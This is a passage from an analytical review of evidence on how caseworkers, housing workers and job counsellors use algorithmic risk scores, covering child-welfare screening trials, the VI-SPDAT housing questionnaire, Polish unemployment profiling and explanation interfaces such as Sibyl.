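The main result only just reaches the usual threshold of p = 0.05. Its 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 0.10 standard deviations to almost no change. For injuries, the interval runs from a 43% fall to a 2% rise. Grimon and Mills chose the six kinds of visit before the trial but did not specify how to combine them. Most of the other methods they tried gave similar results. The weakest result, a 13% fall with p = 0.10, came from counting each relevant visit once.

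The estimates have also changed between versions of the paper. In January 2025, Grimon and Mills reported that injuries fell by 29%, not 21%. In the February 2026 version, they corrected a statistical test that had wrongly made the narrowing of health gaps between social groups look highly significant. They also explained that an earlier draft had included 544 children whose cases went to an overflow team that did not use the tool. They deserve credit for disclosing these changes, but the 21% figure is not settled.

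The size of the effect is also hard to explain. Teams screened out 70% of the children, and these children's harm index was 0.06 standard deviations lower when teams saw the score. Since the two groups faced equal danger at the start, the 30% screened in with the score must have faced more danger than those screened in without it, by 0.06 × 70 / 30, or 0.14 standard deviations. Yet their harm index was later about 0.03 lower. On these figures, the average investigation must have prevented about 0.17 standard deviations more harm when the team had seen a score. That is more than a third of the gap between foster children and the rest, which is a lot to gain from visiting different families. Each figure has a wide margin of error, but together they suggest that the true effect may be smaller than the estimate.

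Much of the result also depends on a few children. The index for those in the worst 1% ranged from 2.6 to 29 standard deviations above average. If the 20 or so children whom the score seems to have kept out of that group would otherwise have been six standard deviations worse off, they alone would account for the whole effect. When Grimon and Mills randomly reshuffled which children had a score, they found a difference as large as the real one only about 4% of the time, so the result is not simply a product of a few extreme cases. They based their estimate that the tool saved at least $1.25 million in public spending, against costs of about $280,000 over two years, on the same 20 children.

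The findings about race rest on even fewer cases. Among children with below-average scores, teams without the tool were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children than other children, while teams with the tool investigated the two groups at similar rates. The sample had only 170 Black children, and some of the groups in this comparison may have had as few as 23.

The Centre for Social Data Analytics, which built the tool, also helped run the trial by supplying the scores and the record of which households had access to them. A coding error by the implementing partner made some children's chance of having a score depend on how many siblings they had, and the original assignment of some others was overwritten. Grimon and Mills adjusted for the first problem and excluded the children affected by the second, and the remaining groups were well matched. The hospital records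 used for the main outcome came from the state's hospital association, not from the developers.

### Whether the score would have done better alone

Since the score predicts harm and teams did not follow it, an agency might wonder whether decisions based on the score alone would have been better. The law ruled out testing this, so Grimon and Mills estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. They assumed, in the score's favour, that children whom workers had investigated but who fell outside that 30% would have been no worse off without the investigation. Even so, workers with the score did slightly better than the score alone, unless an investigation has an implausibly large benefit. The difference was well within the margin of error, so the trial does not show that the combination was better. But using the score alone would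 have led to investigations of more Hispanic and low-income children, with no sign that they would have come to less harm.

Another option is a default like Allegheny County's high-risk protocol. Among children with a score of 20 whom teams screened out without seeing the score, the harm index was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average, so a default might have protected some of them. When teams could see the score, the index was 0.1 standard deviations above average for those they screened out (p = 0.07 for the difference). Teams still screened out many children with a score of 20, but they seem to have chosen them better, so a default would probably help less. In Allegheny County, where the decision involves one screener and one supervisor, Rittenhouse and colleagues found the largest changes where the default applied.

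### Supervisors in Northampton County

A score had a more direct effect in Northampton County, Pennsylvania, where supervisors decide which cases need closer scrutiny. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 4,752 child referrals over 14 months, in which supervisors received a risk score alongside the usual case records. Access to the score led to more foster-care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, and changed little for other children. It also reduced later reports of maltreatment. The researchers found no evidence that it widened racial disparities.

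Here, decisions moved in the direction of the score, probably in part because the score suited the decision. A supervisor with limited time has to guess which cases will go badly, which is close to what a risk score estimates. The legal question a screening team has to answer is much less similar to what the score estimates.

It is less clear that the children in Northampton County were better off. People have fewer occasions to report parents again while their child is in foster care, so later reports might fall even if some of the placements were unnecessary. Removal also seriously harms a family if the child could have stayed home safely. Hospital records would be a better test, as they were in Colorado, because they depend less on where the agency has placed the child.

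### A score for the morning sessions only

Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied a large county in the western United States where teams screen child referrals in one-hour sessions, some in the morning and some in the afternoon. From December 2021 the teams had a risk score from 1 to 20, with a colour from green to red, but the county's computer system could show it only in the morning. The data cover about 130,000 referrals from 2020 to 2023, although the main comparisons use between 7,000 and 23,000 of them.

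Haim and Vaithianathan conclude that the score made teams less likely to screen in low-risk referrals and, when they did screen one in, more likely to choose a less intrusive kind of assessment. It did not affect decisions about higher-risk referrals. The effects were small and faded over time, even as teams consulted the score more often.

The evidence for these conclusions is weak. The best method would be to compare the gap between morning and afternoon decisions before and after the tool was introduced. Haim and Vaithianathan acknowledge that this was impossible because the county's timestamps were too unreliable to show which earlier referrals belonged to which session. Comparing morning with afternoon only after the tool was introduced is risky, because different people report at different times of day. Morning teams screened in 48% of referrals and afternoon teams 37%, the reverse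 of what one would expect if the score mainly reduced investigations.

The results also depend on how the researchers define access to the score. The screen-in rate for low-risk and medium-risk referrals was about nine percentage points lower among teams that used the score than among teams that did not. When a score was available, the rate was about four points lower for the lowest-risk group, which could be chance, and about five points higher for the high-risk group than when no score was available. Teams chose when to use the score, which weakens the first comparison.

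Haim and Vaithianathan also checked whether decisions changed abruptly at the boundaries between colour bands. Referrals just inside the red "very high" band were more likely to lead to an investigation than almost identical referrals just below it. But referrals just above the boundary between "very low" and "low" were less likely to lead to one than those just below, and there was no jump at the other two boundaries. With one increase and one decrease across four boundaries, the jumps could easily be due to chance.

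The fading may not be real, but Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that workers may have learned from the score or learned to ignore it, or that the model may have become less accurate. If workers learned from the score, this method could miss the benefit. The Douglas County trial might have missed it too, because workers could sign up for either session. In the trial by Grimon and Mills, the effect stayed about the same for children who entered in the first three quarters of the sample. It disappeared in the last quarter, but those children had little time to visit a hospital before the data ended.

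### Comparisons across many counties

Eiermann (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact Among US Children*, used a national database of child-welfare investigations to look for effects of risk scores in 121 counties in eight states that adopted them for use during investigations. Nearly all of the counties used a tool called Eckerd Rapid Safety Feedback, which estimates the chance that an agency will confirm maltreatment of the same child again within a year. If the chance is above 50%, the caseworker usually has to review the evidence in depth and a supervisor reviews the file independently, so the caseworker is not left to decide how much weight to give the score.

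Eiermann matched investigations from the year after an agency adopted a risk-scoring tool with similar ones in the same county from the year before. The share in which the agency confirmed maltreatment fell by 0.8 percentage points, or about 4%. It fell by 0.8 points for Black children and 1.2 for Hispanic children, with no significant change for white children. But it rose by 2.1 points among the 10% of children at highest estimated risk. Eiermann estimated the risk levels because the companies' scores were not available. The pattern suggests that the tools drew investigators' attention towards children at high risk.

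The overall fall is less certain than the rise at the top of the risk range. Eiermann also reports a separate effect for each tenth of the range, and these ten effects average to a rise of about 0.3 points. If the groups are of similar size, that average should be close to the overall figure, a fall of 0.8 points. The difference may arise because each group was matched separately, but it shows how much a small effect can depend on the method. The study also has no comparison counties, so other changes in the same year could have contributed.

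The tools did not prevent maltreatment from recurring, which was one of their main aims. After agencies adopted them, children were 1.3 percentage points more likely to have another confirmed case within a year. Eiermann warns against attributing this increase to the tools, because a test with a false adoption date cast doubt on that link. An agency that examines certain families more closely will also tend to confirm more maltreatment in them, even if the children are no worse off.

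Wu (2025), in *Routinized Deference*, is more pessimistic about screening tools. Using data from 2010 to 2023, Wu compared changes in counties that adopted such tools with changes elsewhere. Adoption did not increase the number of investigations, but the share that ended in confirmed maltreatment fell by about 15%. At the 2019 national rate of 195 confirmations per 1,000 investigations, that would mean about 29 fewer. Investigations also took about a week longer. The share fell only for referrals from professionals, such as teachers and doctors, and by similar amounts for white and non-white children.

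Wu calls the cause "routinised deference". Wu argues that busy workers accept the algorithm's recommendations and spend their time checking its output and handling exceptions, so they analyse cases less carefully and investigate the wrong families. If that is right, a score could lead workers to make more errors with less doubt, since a worker who defers has little reason to hesitate.

The fall in confirmations may be real, but national records of outcomes do not include screeners' reasoning. Researchers who watched screeners or read their notes found little sign of routine deference to scores. Teams in Douglas County explained away surprising scores, screeners in Allegheny County overrode many defaults, and teams in the trial by Grimon and Mills did not investigate high scorers more often. Another possible explanation is that a score based on history leads an agency to visit more families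 whose latest report is weak but whose past is worrying. Fewer of those visits would end in a confirmed allegation, even if more of them led to useful help.

Eiermann and Wu both found that agencies confirmed less maltreatment after adopting a tool, but they largely disagree about what that means. Eiermann holds that fewer confirmations among low-risk children can be a sign of better targeting, while Wu sees the overall drop as a sign that agencies have become worse at finding abuse. Neither could check the children's health, which might have shown who was right.

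### Who saw the score, and when

| Study | Who had the score | When they saw it | What the researchers compared | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grimon and Mills | Screening teams of about five | After hearing the allegation, before the main discussion | Households with and without a score, at random | Same number of investigations, fewer injuries |
| Douglas County trial | Screening teams of at least three | After a first discussion | Teams with and without a score, at random | Small changes in decisions |
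| Baron and colleagues | Supervisors | When choosing cases for closer scrutiny | Referrals with and without a score, at random | More placements and services at the highest risk, fewer later reports |
| Haim and Vaithianathan | Screening teams of up to four | During morning sessions | Morning and afternoon sessions | Small effects that faded |
| Eiermann | Investigators and their supervisors | During an investigation | The same counties before and after adoption | More confirmed maltreatment at the highest risk, slightly less overall |
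| Wu | Screening staff | At screening | Counties that adopted a tool and others | Fewer confirmations, longer investigations |

Staff in all these places had the family's records as well as the score, but they used the score for different decisions. In Northampton County and Eiermann's 121 counties, staff were deciding which known cases deserved more attention, and they did more for the children at highest risk. The score changed the overall pattern of decisions much less where teams had to decide whether a new allegation justified an investigation.

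The two randomised trials in Colorado are the most alike, because both gave similar scores to similar teams. They may differ mainly in what the researchers measured. Grimon and Mills would have found little if they had looked only at investigation rates, and they point out that the Douglas County trial was too small to detect effects on children. The Douglas County tool might have prevented some injuries that nobody counted.

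But the procedures also differed. Douglas County teams opened the score after making a preliminary decision, whereas teams in the other county saw it before the main discussion, so it could influence which questions they asked. Workers there also seem to have understood the tool better than those in Douglas County. At the end of the trial, supervisors correctly recalled that the score summarised a family's history and did not cover every kind of risk. Neither county randomly varied the order of the meeting or the training, so it is impossible to tell how much either contributed.

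## Scores for housing priority and for job seekers

Agencies outside child welfare also use scores, often to ration help. Homelessness services in North America use them to rank people for housing, and Poland's job centres used them from 2014 to 2019 to sort unemployed people into three groups. Housing workers describe many ways to get round scores they disagree with, but Polish counsellors almost never changed the scores they were given.

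### How a questionnaire ranks people for housing

Since 2012 the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) has required the communities it funds to assess homeless people in a standard way and put the most vulnerable first. Many communities chose the VI-SPDAT (Vulnerability Index-Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool), a short interview developed by the consultancy OrgCode and the non-profit Community Solutions. By 2015 more than a quarter of the roughly 400 local networks that coordinate homelessness services reported using it, according to the USC Center for AI in Society's *Coordinated Entry System Triage Tool Research and Refinement* (2023), the report of a three-year project in Los Angeles.

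The interview covers a person's housing history, risks, daily life and health, and relies mainly on what the person says. Certain answers earn a point. The third version of the form, reproduced in San Bernardino County's *VI SPDAT V3 Single Adults* (2024), gives one point to people who have a diagnosed and documented disabling condition and have been homeless either continuously for a year or more or in four or more episodes that add up to a year. Someone who has slept outside for ten years but has never seen a doctor would not get that point.

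The second version gives a total from 0 to 17. A score of 8 or more indicates permanent supportive housing, which combines a long-term rent subsidy with support services. A score from 4 to 7 indicates rapid re-housing, a short-term subsidy, and a lower score indicates no housing programme. Because there are far too few homes, some communities also used the total to rank everyone in a queue. Los Angeles did so for years, according to *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services* (2025).

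When a housing worker raises one client's score, other people move down the queue. A worker who gets a client a home has usually kept someone else from getting it, and may never have met that person. A call screener who overrides a risk score, by contrast, changes what happens to one family and perhaps how busy the investigators are.

### Two interviews, two scores

Molly Brown and Camilla Cummings studied the first version of the VI-SPDAT in a Midwestern county. Of the people who took the interview twice, 89% got a different score the second time (*New Research on the Reliability and Validity of the VI-SPDAT*, Homeless Hub, 2018).

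That figure counts even one-point changes, so it is less alarming than it sounds. If nobody's circumstances changed and each score contained a random error with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, about 89% of pairs would differ. But an error of that size would still matter a great deal. Someone whose scores would average 9 over many interviews would score 7 or less about 27% of the time, and so miss the threshold for supportive housing. Some of the observed changes in score probably reflected real changes in people's circumstances, since a person's health or safety can change within weeks.

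A larger study from Utah separated the effect of the interviewer from the effect of time. It used state records from 2014 to 2022, including 7,169 people who took the VI-SPDAT and 4,526 who took the SPDAT, a longer assessment by the same developer. *Research Identifies Limitations to Reliability of Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tools* (2025), a summary by the National Low Income Housing Coalition, reports that two assessments agreed better when the same interviewer did both. Agreement fell over time whether or not the interviewer changed, most sharply between six months and a year. The VI-SPDAT's questions also fitted together poorly as a measure of one thing, while the SPDAT's fitted together well.

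The researchers suggest that people speak more openly to a worker they know. That is plausible, but a worker who remembers the first score, or has a fixed opinion of the client, would also tend to give a similar score the second time. Agreement between different workers is the better test of reliability, and it was lower than agreement between the same worker's two scores.

The evidence on validity is worse. The Los Angeles team compared 71,747 assessments from 2015 to 2018 with what happened to each person over the next two years. With help from a board made up largely of people who had been homeless, it counted events such as jail, hospital stays, psychiatric holds and death as signs of vulnerability. The VI-SPDAT predicted these events little better than random guessing. Black and Latino clients also tended to score lower than white clients, even when they were more likely to come to harm.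 *Chronically Inaccurate* (Rehn, 2026) found a similar pattern in Utah's records, where men, older adults, veterans and people from ethnic minorities scored lower than others despite often facing higher risk.

Brown and Cummings also found that the score barely predicted who would return to homelessness after getting a home. This finding is weaker evidence against the tool, because people with high scores were supposed to get the most support, which may have lowered their risk.

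### Raising a score that seems too low

Workers sometimes interview a client again when the VI-SPDAT score does not match their own view of the person's vulnerability. *The Datafication of Care in Public Homelessness Services* (Moon, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) cites this finding from earlier interviews by Naveena Karusala and co-workers. In these cases, the new score makes official a judgement the worker has already made.

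When one Los Angeles agency was discussing how to help a client "increase their housing score", a provider there would raise the subject with the client a week or two in advance, outline the questions so that the client could prepare answers, and then schedule the interview. This could be coaching, but it could also be the only way to get true answers, because the form asks about matters such as drug use, sex work and mental illness, and staff often put these questions to a stranger at a first meeting. One client did not realise that the conversation was an assessment. In the project's survey of 45 providers, more than two thirds said that the sensitivity of the questions was a serious problem, and 52% said the same of clients' trust.

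A higher second score may therefore be more accurate than the first. But repeating the interview can also raise a score by chance. With the same random error of 2.5 points, the higher of two scores will average about 1.4 points above the client's mean score, even if the client has nothing new to disclose. Workers do not re-interview everyone. If they re-interview only clients whose scores seem too low, and keep the higher score, those clients gain an advantage over people in the same situation whose worker is less persistent or who have no worker.

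A second interview differs from the altered answers that Bosk found on child-welfare forms because it is an ordinary part of the system and may bring out new facts. But an agency that sees a score rise from 6 to 9 can't tell from its records whether the client became more vulnerable, trusted the worker more, learned which answers earned points, or was lucky.

### A score from county records

Some agencies have replaced the interview with a predictive risk model, partly to avoid these problems. Allegheny County did so after a 2018 analysis found that the VI-SPDAT was poor at identifying the people at greatest risk, according to *Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing* (2024). Kuo, Jones and colleagues (2023) studied one such model in an unnamed US county in *Understanding Frontline Workers' and Unhoused Individuals' Perspectives on AI Used in Homeless Services*.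 The homes that became available there could serve fewer than half of the people who needed one.

A worker checks that the person is eligible and then presses a button to run the model. The model uses the person's records from the county's data warehouse to estimate the chance of three things over the next 12 months if the person stays homeless: more than four emergency-room visits, at least one mental health inpatient stay funded by Medicaid, and at least one jail booking. It turns these estimates into a score from 1 to 10, which determines which waiting lists the person joins.

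The county allows workers to bypass the score in two ways. They can run an alternative assessment, based on the old questionnaire, if the person has less than 90 days of county data or if the score does not seem to reflect their vulnerability. In rare cases, they can file a request for priority. But one worker said about using the alternative assessment, "we're really not supposed to do that". The same worker had to argue hard for a man with schizophrenia who had lived in abandoned houses for two years but scored only 3.

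Kuo and colleagues interviewed four county workers, five staff from non-profit services and 12 people who were or had been homeless. They showed each person comic strips about how the model worked, with blank panels for their own ideas. The most common objections concerned what the records leave out. A person who has been mistreated in hospital may stop going, and their records will then show fewer emergency visits. One worker described somebody who had visited the emergency room every week and then moved into a tent, where their health was probably getting worse. Visits to free clinics and street doctors may leave no record, and young people who have only just become homeless may not have one either. A service provider thought that a young woman newly alone on the street was in more danger than a man who had lived there for years, but that she would score close to zero.

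These are good reasons to distrust a low score but weaker reasons to distrust a high one, since a person with many recent hospital stays and jail bookings probably does need help. Workers also notice clients the model seems to have missed more easily than they notice the people who would wait longer if those clients moved up. To know whether the adjustments improve the list, the county would have to compare the people workers moved up with those who moved down as a result. Kuo and colleagues' interviews don't allow that comparison, and they don't show how often workers used either route.

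The county also withheld from its staff how the model weighs different facts. One worker recalled a supervisor's advice not to ask "what's in the sausage". Workers developed their own theories, as workers at the Allegheny hotline did. They thought the score was wrong and had trouble acting on that belief, but they do not seem to have been unsure about the clients they described. One worker said that when a score qualified someone for nothing, both the worker and the client were "helpless".

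The alternative assessment brings back the weaknesses of a questionnaire. One formerly homeless person said, "I'm a really good test taker. That's how I got in."

### Case conferences and new ways of ranking

Before offering anyone a home, many communities hold a case conference, where staff from several agencies discuss the people near the top of the list and decide whom to refer to the next opening. They can move someone up because of a recent assault, for example, or pass over someone if the available flat is unsuitable. An advantage over a worker's private decision to re-interview a client is that the participants have to compare people with each other. But a client whose worker is absent or unpersuasive may lose out. HUD's *Qualitative Case Study of the Coordinated Entry for All System*, about King County, Washington, records concerns about how the county ran its case conferences and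 about the accuracy, reliability and racial bias of the VI-SPDAT. It studied people's perceptions, so it cannot show whether the conferences led to better choices than the score would have.

OrgCode announced in December 2020 that communities should phase out the VI-SPDAT, but no single tool has replaced it. Homebase's *Napa VI-SPDAT Single Adult Facilitation Guide* (2025) shows that Napa County, California, was still using it in April 2025. Other communities have written their own forms, such as Indiana BoS CoC's *Coordinated Entry Assessment* (2025). In 2026, Austin was still collecting ideas from other communities for Austin ECHO's *Review of Best Practices to Inform Austin/Travis County CE Redesign* (2026).

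The Los Angeles team cut the questionnaire from 35 questions to 19, reworded most of them and chose new weights by machine learning. By its own measures, accuracy rose by 11%, and bias fell from 5.9% to 0.7% for Black clients and from 3.2% to 0.2% for Latino clients. These results come from past answers to the original questions, so the reworded form may perform differently. The team advised against setting a minimum score for housing. Los Angeles has since stopped using the VI-SPDAT score to rank people and now treats it as one factor in eligibility. A one-point error therefore matters less for most people, but it can still exclude someone close to a threshold.

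King County stopped ranking people by vulnerability and instead used how long they had been homeless. Two caseworkers using good records should agree on that length of time, so it is probably more reliable than an interview score. It is less clear that it identifies the people in most danger. The King County Regional Homelessness Authority's *Assessment Pilot Workgroup Updates* (2025) sets out a plan to return to an assessment after a review of four alternatives to the VI-SPDAT.

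Toronto has moved furthest away from using a single score. Moon and colleagues interviewed 31 staff there and observed 21 at work for about 60 hours. The city had avoided tools like the VI-SPDAT because the people it consulted considered them biased. Staff assess people throughout their stay and update the record as trust grows. In one case, a man who had come straight from hospital and could hardly manage the stairs told a shelter worker that he had no medical problems. The worker wrote that down, let him rest, and left a housing worker to raise the subject again later.

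Staff liked this approach, and it keeps one bad interview from determining a person's priority. But it doesn't make workers consistent. Moon and colleagues watched six workers admit people to shelters, and each did it differently. Shelter workers still label each person as having low, medium or high needs, and only some write down their reasons. Toronto also still ranks people, giving priority on some housing lists to particular groups, including Indigenous people and people who have been homeless for a long time.

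### When almost nobody gets a home

Recent research suggests that the rule for turning scores into offers can matter as much as the scores. Moon and Guha (2026) compare two such rules mathematically in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*. Strict ranking gives everyone in the highest category a home before anyone in the next, while weighted shares give each category a fixed proportion of the homes.

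In an invented example, 20 of 100 homeless people are in a high-need category and 80 are in a lower one. Group X has 40 members, 15 of them in the high-need category, and group Y has 60 members, 5 of them in that category. People in the same category have the same chance of getting a home.

| Homes available | Rule | Share of X housed | Share of Y housed | X's chance relative to Y's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
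| 60 | Strict ranking | 69% | 54% | 1.3 times |
| 10 | Strict ranking | 19% | 4% | 4.5 times |
| 10 | Half the homes for each category | 13% | 8% | 1.7 times |

Under strict ranking, the gap between the groups is about 15 percentage points whether there are 60 homes or 10. But with only 10 homes, a member of Y has less than a quarter of the chance that a member of X has, and may well feel that the system is closed to people like them. Reserving half the homes for the lower category reduces that difference, but then five of the ten homes go to people with less need, while 15 people with high need get none.

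A more accurate score can further widen the relative gap between groups' chances of getting help. In *The Accuracy Trap*, Moon, Tamura and Guha (2026) derive a formula in which the ratio between two groups' chances grows roughly as exp(t × ρ × Δ). The score needed to get help is t, which rises with scarcity, ρ is how closely the score tracks true risk, and Δ is the difference in average risk between the groups. If Δ is half a standard deviation and an agency can help about 4.5% of people, it would help 6.7% of the higher-risk group and 2.3% of the other with a perfect score. With ρ at 0.4, the figures would be about 5.4% and 3.6%. The researchers tested the idea on child-welfare and cancer records, not on housing.

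They describe imprecision, including the variation from workers' discretion, as an accidental buffer for the group that the ranking places lower. This is arithmetically true but a poor defence of discretion. If the difference in risk is real, the buffer gives help to people who need it less. If the difference comes from biased records, correcting that bias directly would be better than relying on errors to offset it. Workers who move clients up because they know something that the score lacks also make the ranking more accurate, so their adjustments need not act as a buffer.

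### Three profiles for the unemployed in Poland

Poland changed its employment law in 2014 to introduce profiling for the unemployed. A counsellor at a job centre completed a computer questionnaire with each newly unemployed person. The questionnaire used 24 pieces of information. Some came from the person's registration, such as age, sex, education and disability, and others came from the interview, such as what made it hard to find work and what the person was doing about it. The counsellor chose the closest answer from a fixed list, and the computer awarded points and assigned the person one of three profiles.

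Profile I was for people who needed little beyond information about vacancies. People in profile II were eligible for most of the centre's programmes, including training and subsidised work. Profile III was for people the system rated as far from employment, who were eligible only for a few special programmes that many centres did not run. About 2% of people were in profile I, 65% in profile II and 33% in profile III. Unemployed people could not see how many points each answer was worth and had no formal way to appeal.

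The profile was officially only a recommendation, since the counsellor could change it and give a reason. Counsellors did so in 0.58% of cases, according to official figures that the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group, published in *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015). The foundation attributed the low rate to a lack of time, fear of trouble with supervisors and a belief that the computer was objective.

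Poland's human rights commissioner challenged the scheme in court, and in 2018 the Constitutional Tribunal ruled that parliament, not a minister, had to define what personal data the job centres could collect for profiling. The government abandoned profiling in 2019, though not because anyone had shown that the profiles were inaccurate.

An acceptance rate above 99% does not guarantee consistency, because it measures only how often counsellors kept the profile the computer assigned. Two counsellors who heard the same account of a job search could pick different answers from the list, and the computer would then assign different profiles, which both counsellors might accept. The rate also does not show that the profiles were right.

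### Why housing workers adjusted and Polish counsellors accepted

The contrast is partly due to differences in the evidence. The Polish figure is a count of official changes, whereas the housing studies report what workers say they do, without measuring how often. A count of overrides would also leave out second interviews that produce a higher score. Some Polish counsellors may likewise have chosen answers to get the profile they wanted, which the official figure would not include.

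Still, 0.58% is very low. Even if all of those changes had concerned people in profile III, which restricted a person's options the most, counsellors would have changed fewer than 2% of profile III assignments.

Lack of time must have discouraged some changes, but it cannot be the main difference between the two settings. Housing workers are busy too, and preparing a client for a second interview takes much longer than typing a reason into a computer.

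The need to justify a change is a more likely explanation, but it isn't sufficient on its own. Supervisors at the Allegheny hotline also had to give a written reason, but they overrode the high-risk default for about one child in five. A requirement to give reasons probably deters people most when they expect their managers to object. It also deters them only from official overrides. A housing worker who repeats an interview does not have to argue that the first score was wrong, because the new score replaces it.

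The consequences of the score seem to matter more. In housing, one point can decide whether a client sleeps indoors, and the worker may meet that client on the street the next day. For most job seekers in Poland, the profile made less difference. Two thirds were in profile II, which let the counsellor choose among most programmes, so changing it would have achieved little. That does not explain why counsellors accepted profile III, which denied people most kinds of help.

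The two groups of workers also differed in how well they knew their clients. An outreach worker may have known a client for months and seen how they live, which gives the worker a reason to doubt a low score and an argument to put to colleagues. A Polish counsellor often had only a short interview, much of it taken up by the questions that produced the profile. With so little other information, counsellors may rarely have reached a judgement that clearly differed from the computer's. If this is the main reason they changed so few profiles, making changes easier to justify would have raised the number only slightly. Counsellors would also have needed more time with people before the computer assigned a profile.

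## Interfaces, explanations and training designed to help workers use a score

Many workers who doubt a score have only a number or a risk level to judge it by. Researchers have tried giving them the reasons for the score, a way to adjust it, practice in using it, and software that reads case notes. New York City has instead given its score to a separate team of reviewers. Most tests asked workers for their opinions and did not measure whether decisions became more accurate or consistent.

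### Sibyl and the reasons behind a score

For *Sibyl* (2021), Zytek, Liu and colleagues worked for a year with 19 social workers and supervisors in Larimer County, Colorado, which was introducing a model that predicts removal from home within two years. They first spent two days watching screeners work without the model. In a later simulated session, they split the staff into three teams, gave each team seven to nine old referrals with scores from 1 to 20, and asked how the scores had affected the team's decisions.

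The teams did not trust the score and tended to ignore it when it contradicted their intuition. They had no settled way to handle such disagreements. One team reexamined a family's history to find out why a score was so high, but another was merely surprised that a score was so low. The second team also said it did not know enough about what the score meant to use it accurately, and worried that people would look at the number and stop thinking.

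The researchers designed five pages to go with the score. They got the idea for the details page from watching screeners spend most of their time on a family's risk factors, according to MIT's *Making machine learning more useful to high-stakes decision makers*. Thirteen screeners and 12 data or social scientists with no screening experience then tested four of the pages. The percentages are the share of cases in which participants called a page helpful.

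| Page | What it shows | Screeners | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case-Specific Details | The facts that raised or lowered this child's score | 91.8% | 90.7% |
| Factor Distributions | Facts about earlier children with the same score, and how many entered care | 20.5% | 8.0% |
| Sandbox | How the score would change if some facts were different | 16.4% | 22.6% |
| Factor Importance | The facts that matter most to the model in general | 0% | 0% |
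| Similar Cases | What happened to earlier children with similar records | Not tested | Not tested |

The researchers dropped Similar Cases after screeners objected that the agency discouraged them from basing a decision on another family's case. Screeners thought the two pages about the model in general had too much to read while making a decision but might be useful in training. They saw the Sandbox as a tool for supervisors and worried that people would treat it as advice. If changing a fact in the Sandbox lowers the score, changing it in real life would not necessarily make the child safer.

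Case-Specific Details uses a method called SHAP, which divides the difference between one child's prediction and the average prediction among the facts in the model. In a model that simply adds up weighted facts, each contribution is roughly the weight multiplied by the distance from the average. Suppose each earlier referral adds 0.2 to the prediction and the average child has four. For a child with two, the contribution is 0.2 × (2 − 4), or −0.4, and the page shows a blue bar under "protective factors". The bar means only that the child has fewer earlier referrals than the average reported child, which is hardly a sign of safety. One participant noticed a large blue bar for two parents with missing dates of birth and could not imagine how that was protective.

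Larimer County's model is a type of regression that researchers often call easy to interpret, but many of its 461 inputs confused people. Age appeared both as a number and as a set of true-or-false categories, and the two could seem to contradict each other. The final version merges such inputs, shows only the ten largest contributions unless the user asks for more, and replaces "true" and "false" with plain statements.

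In the simulation, participants read real callers' accounts with the names changed, but a program had generated the family records behind the scores, so an account and its score did not always match. Participants chose whether to screen in each referral and rated their confidence, their trust in the model and the pages' helpfulness. Nobody made the same decisions without the pages, and the generated records had no real outcomes, so the study could not measure accuracy. The participants' choices could have shown how often they agreed with each other, but the researchers analysed only the participants' ratings and comments. Case-Specific Details was the default page, which probably helped its rating. One of the four researchers, Rhema Vaithianathan, had led the development of the model.

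The 91.8% therefore measures satisfaction, and the comments suggest that satisfaction depended partly on whether screeners agreed with the score. The most common reason screeners gave for trusting a score was that it matched their intuition. The pages also did not stop less knowledgeable users from deferring to the score. Non-experts said they had used the model "a lot" or "a great deal" in 46.4% of cases, compared with 15.6% for screeners. One non-expert said they had no idea what was going on in a case and deferred completely to the model.

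### Ten designs for the Allegheny hotline

*Why Do I Care What's Similar?* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) covers a wider range of designs, ten in all. The researchers interviewed 12 of the 13 Allegheny County call screeners and supervisors from their other study of the hotline, during the same two visits. Most of the designs were sketches with example cases, and nobody used them to make a decision. Some participants didn't have time to discuss every design.

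| Design | Staff who thought it would help at least somewhat |
|---|---|
| Let workers add or remove facts and recalculate the score | 8 of 8 |
| Point out facts that the worker may have missed | 6 of 7 |
| List the facts the tool used beside those it could not consider | 6 of 8 |
| Show what happened in similar past cases | 6 of 9 |
| Give workers feedback on their own past decisions | 4 of 6 |

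Staff liked the lists of facts because they could check them against what they knew, but short labels didn't give them enough detail. When a sketch included the fact that a referral was a mother's fourth, one screener wanted to know what was in the earlier reports, since they might all be about the same incident or come from people retaliating against each other. A supervisor wanted to see which facts the tool used and how much each one counted.

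Some experimental evidence supports telling people what a score leaves out. In a demand-forecasting study by Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong, people's errors fell by a quarter when they knew which facts the algorithm had used. A list of the facts behind a risk score could be the same for every family, so an agency could print it beside the score without building a new interface.

The design that let workers change the calculation was among the most popular, but it carries more risk. The hotline's rules require screeners to include some people who have no part in the child's life, such as distant or deceased relatives, and staff wanted to remove them from the calculation. A supervisor also wanted to weigh a father's jail sentence from ten years earlier against his later good conduct. As safeguards, staff suggested showing both the original and adjusted scores on the screen and requiring workers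 to explain each change. This would leave a better record than the altered answers on State A's form or Wisconsin's CANS.

An adjusted score would still be hard to interpret. The developers chose the model's weights using all the facts together and tested its accuracy on complete records, so nobody would know how accurate it was after workers had removed some facts. If workers removed only the facts that seemed unfair to parents, scores would also be too low on average.

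Letting workers edit the calculation could also add to disagreement between them. The disagreement formula assumes that every worker sees the same score, but their edits will make it differ. One screener might remove an old jail record and lower a score from 13 to 12, while a colleague leaves it at 13. If every child in the home was at least seven and the protocols used the adjusted score, the first screener would see a default to screen out and the second would not.

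### Similar cases and uncertain scores

Staff disagreed most sharply about whether workers should see similar past cases. Some thought seeing them would make decisions more standard or help justify a recommendation, while others thought it would entrench existing biases. One supervisor rejected the idea: "I don't care if your neighbor's case is kind of like yours."

This objection applies to statistical prediction in general, because a risk score is also based on what happened to other families. But the score draws on thousands of them, while the sketch showed only the three most similar cases. Suppose that children with a certain score have a 14% chance of removal, as at a score of 15 in the Colorado county that Grimon and Mills studied. Showing workers that percentage would be shorter and much more accurate than showing them three cases. The chance that none of three such children was removed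 is 0.86³, or 64%, and a worker who saw those three might conclude that there was little risk. There is a 31% chance that exactly one was removed, which would make the risk look like one in three. Two screeners could reach opposite conclusions about similar families depending on which three cases appeared.

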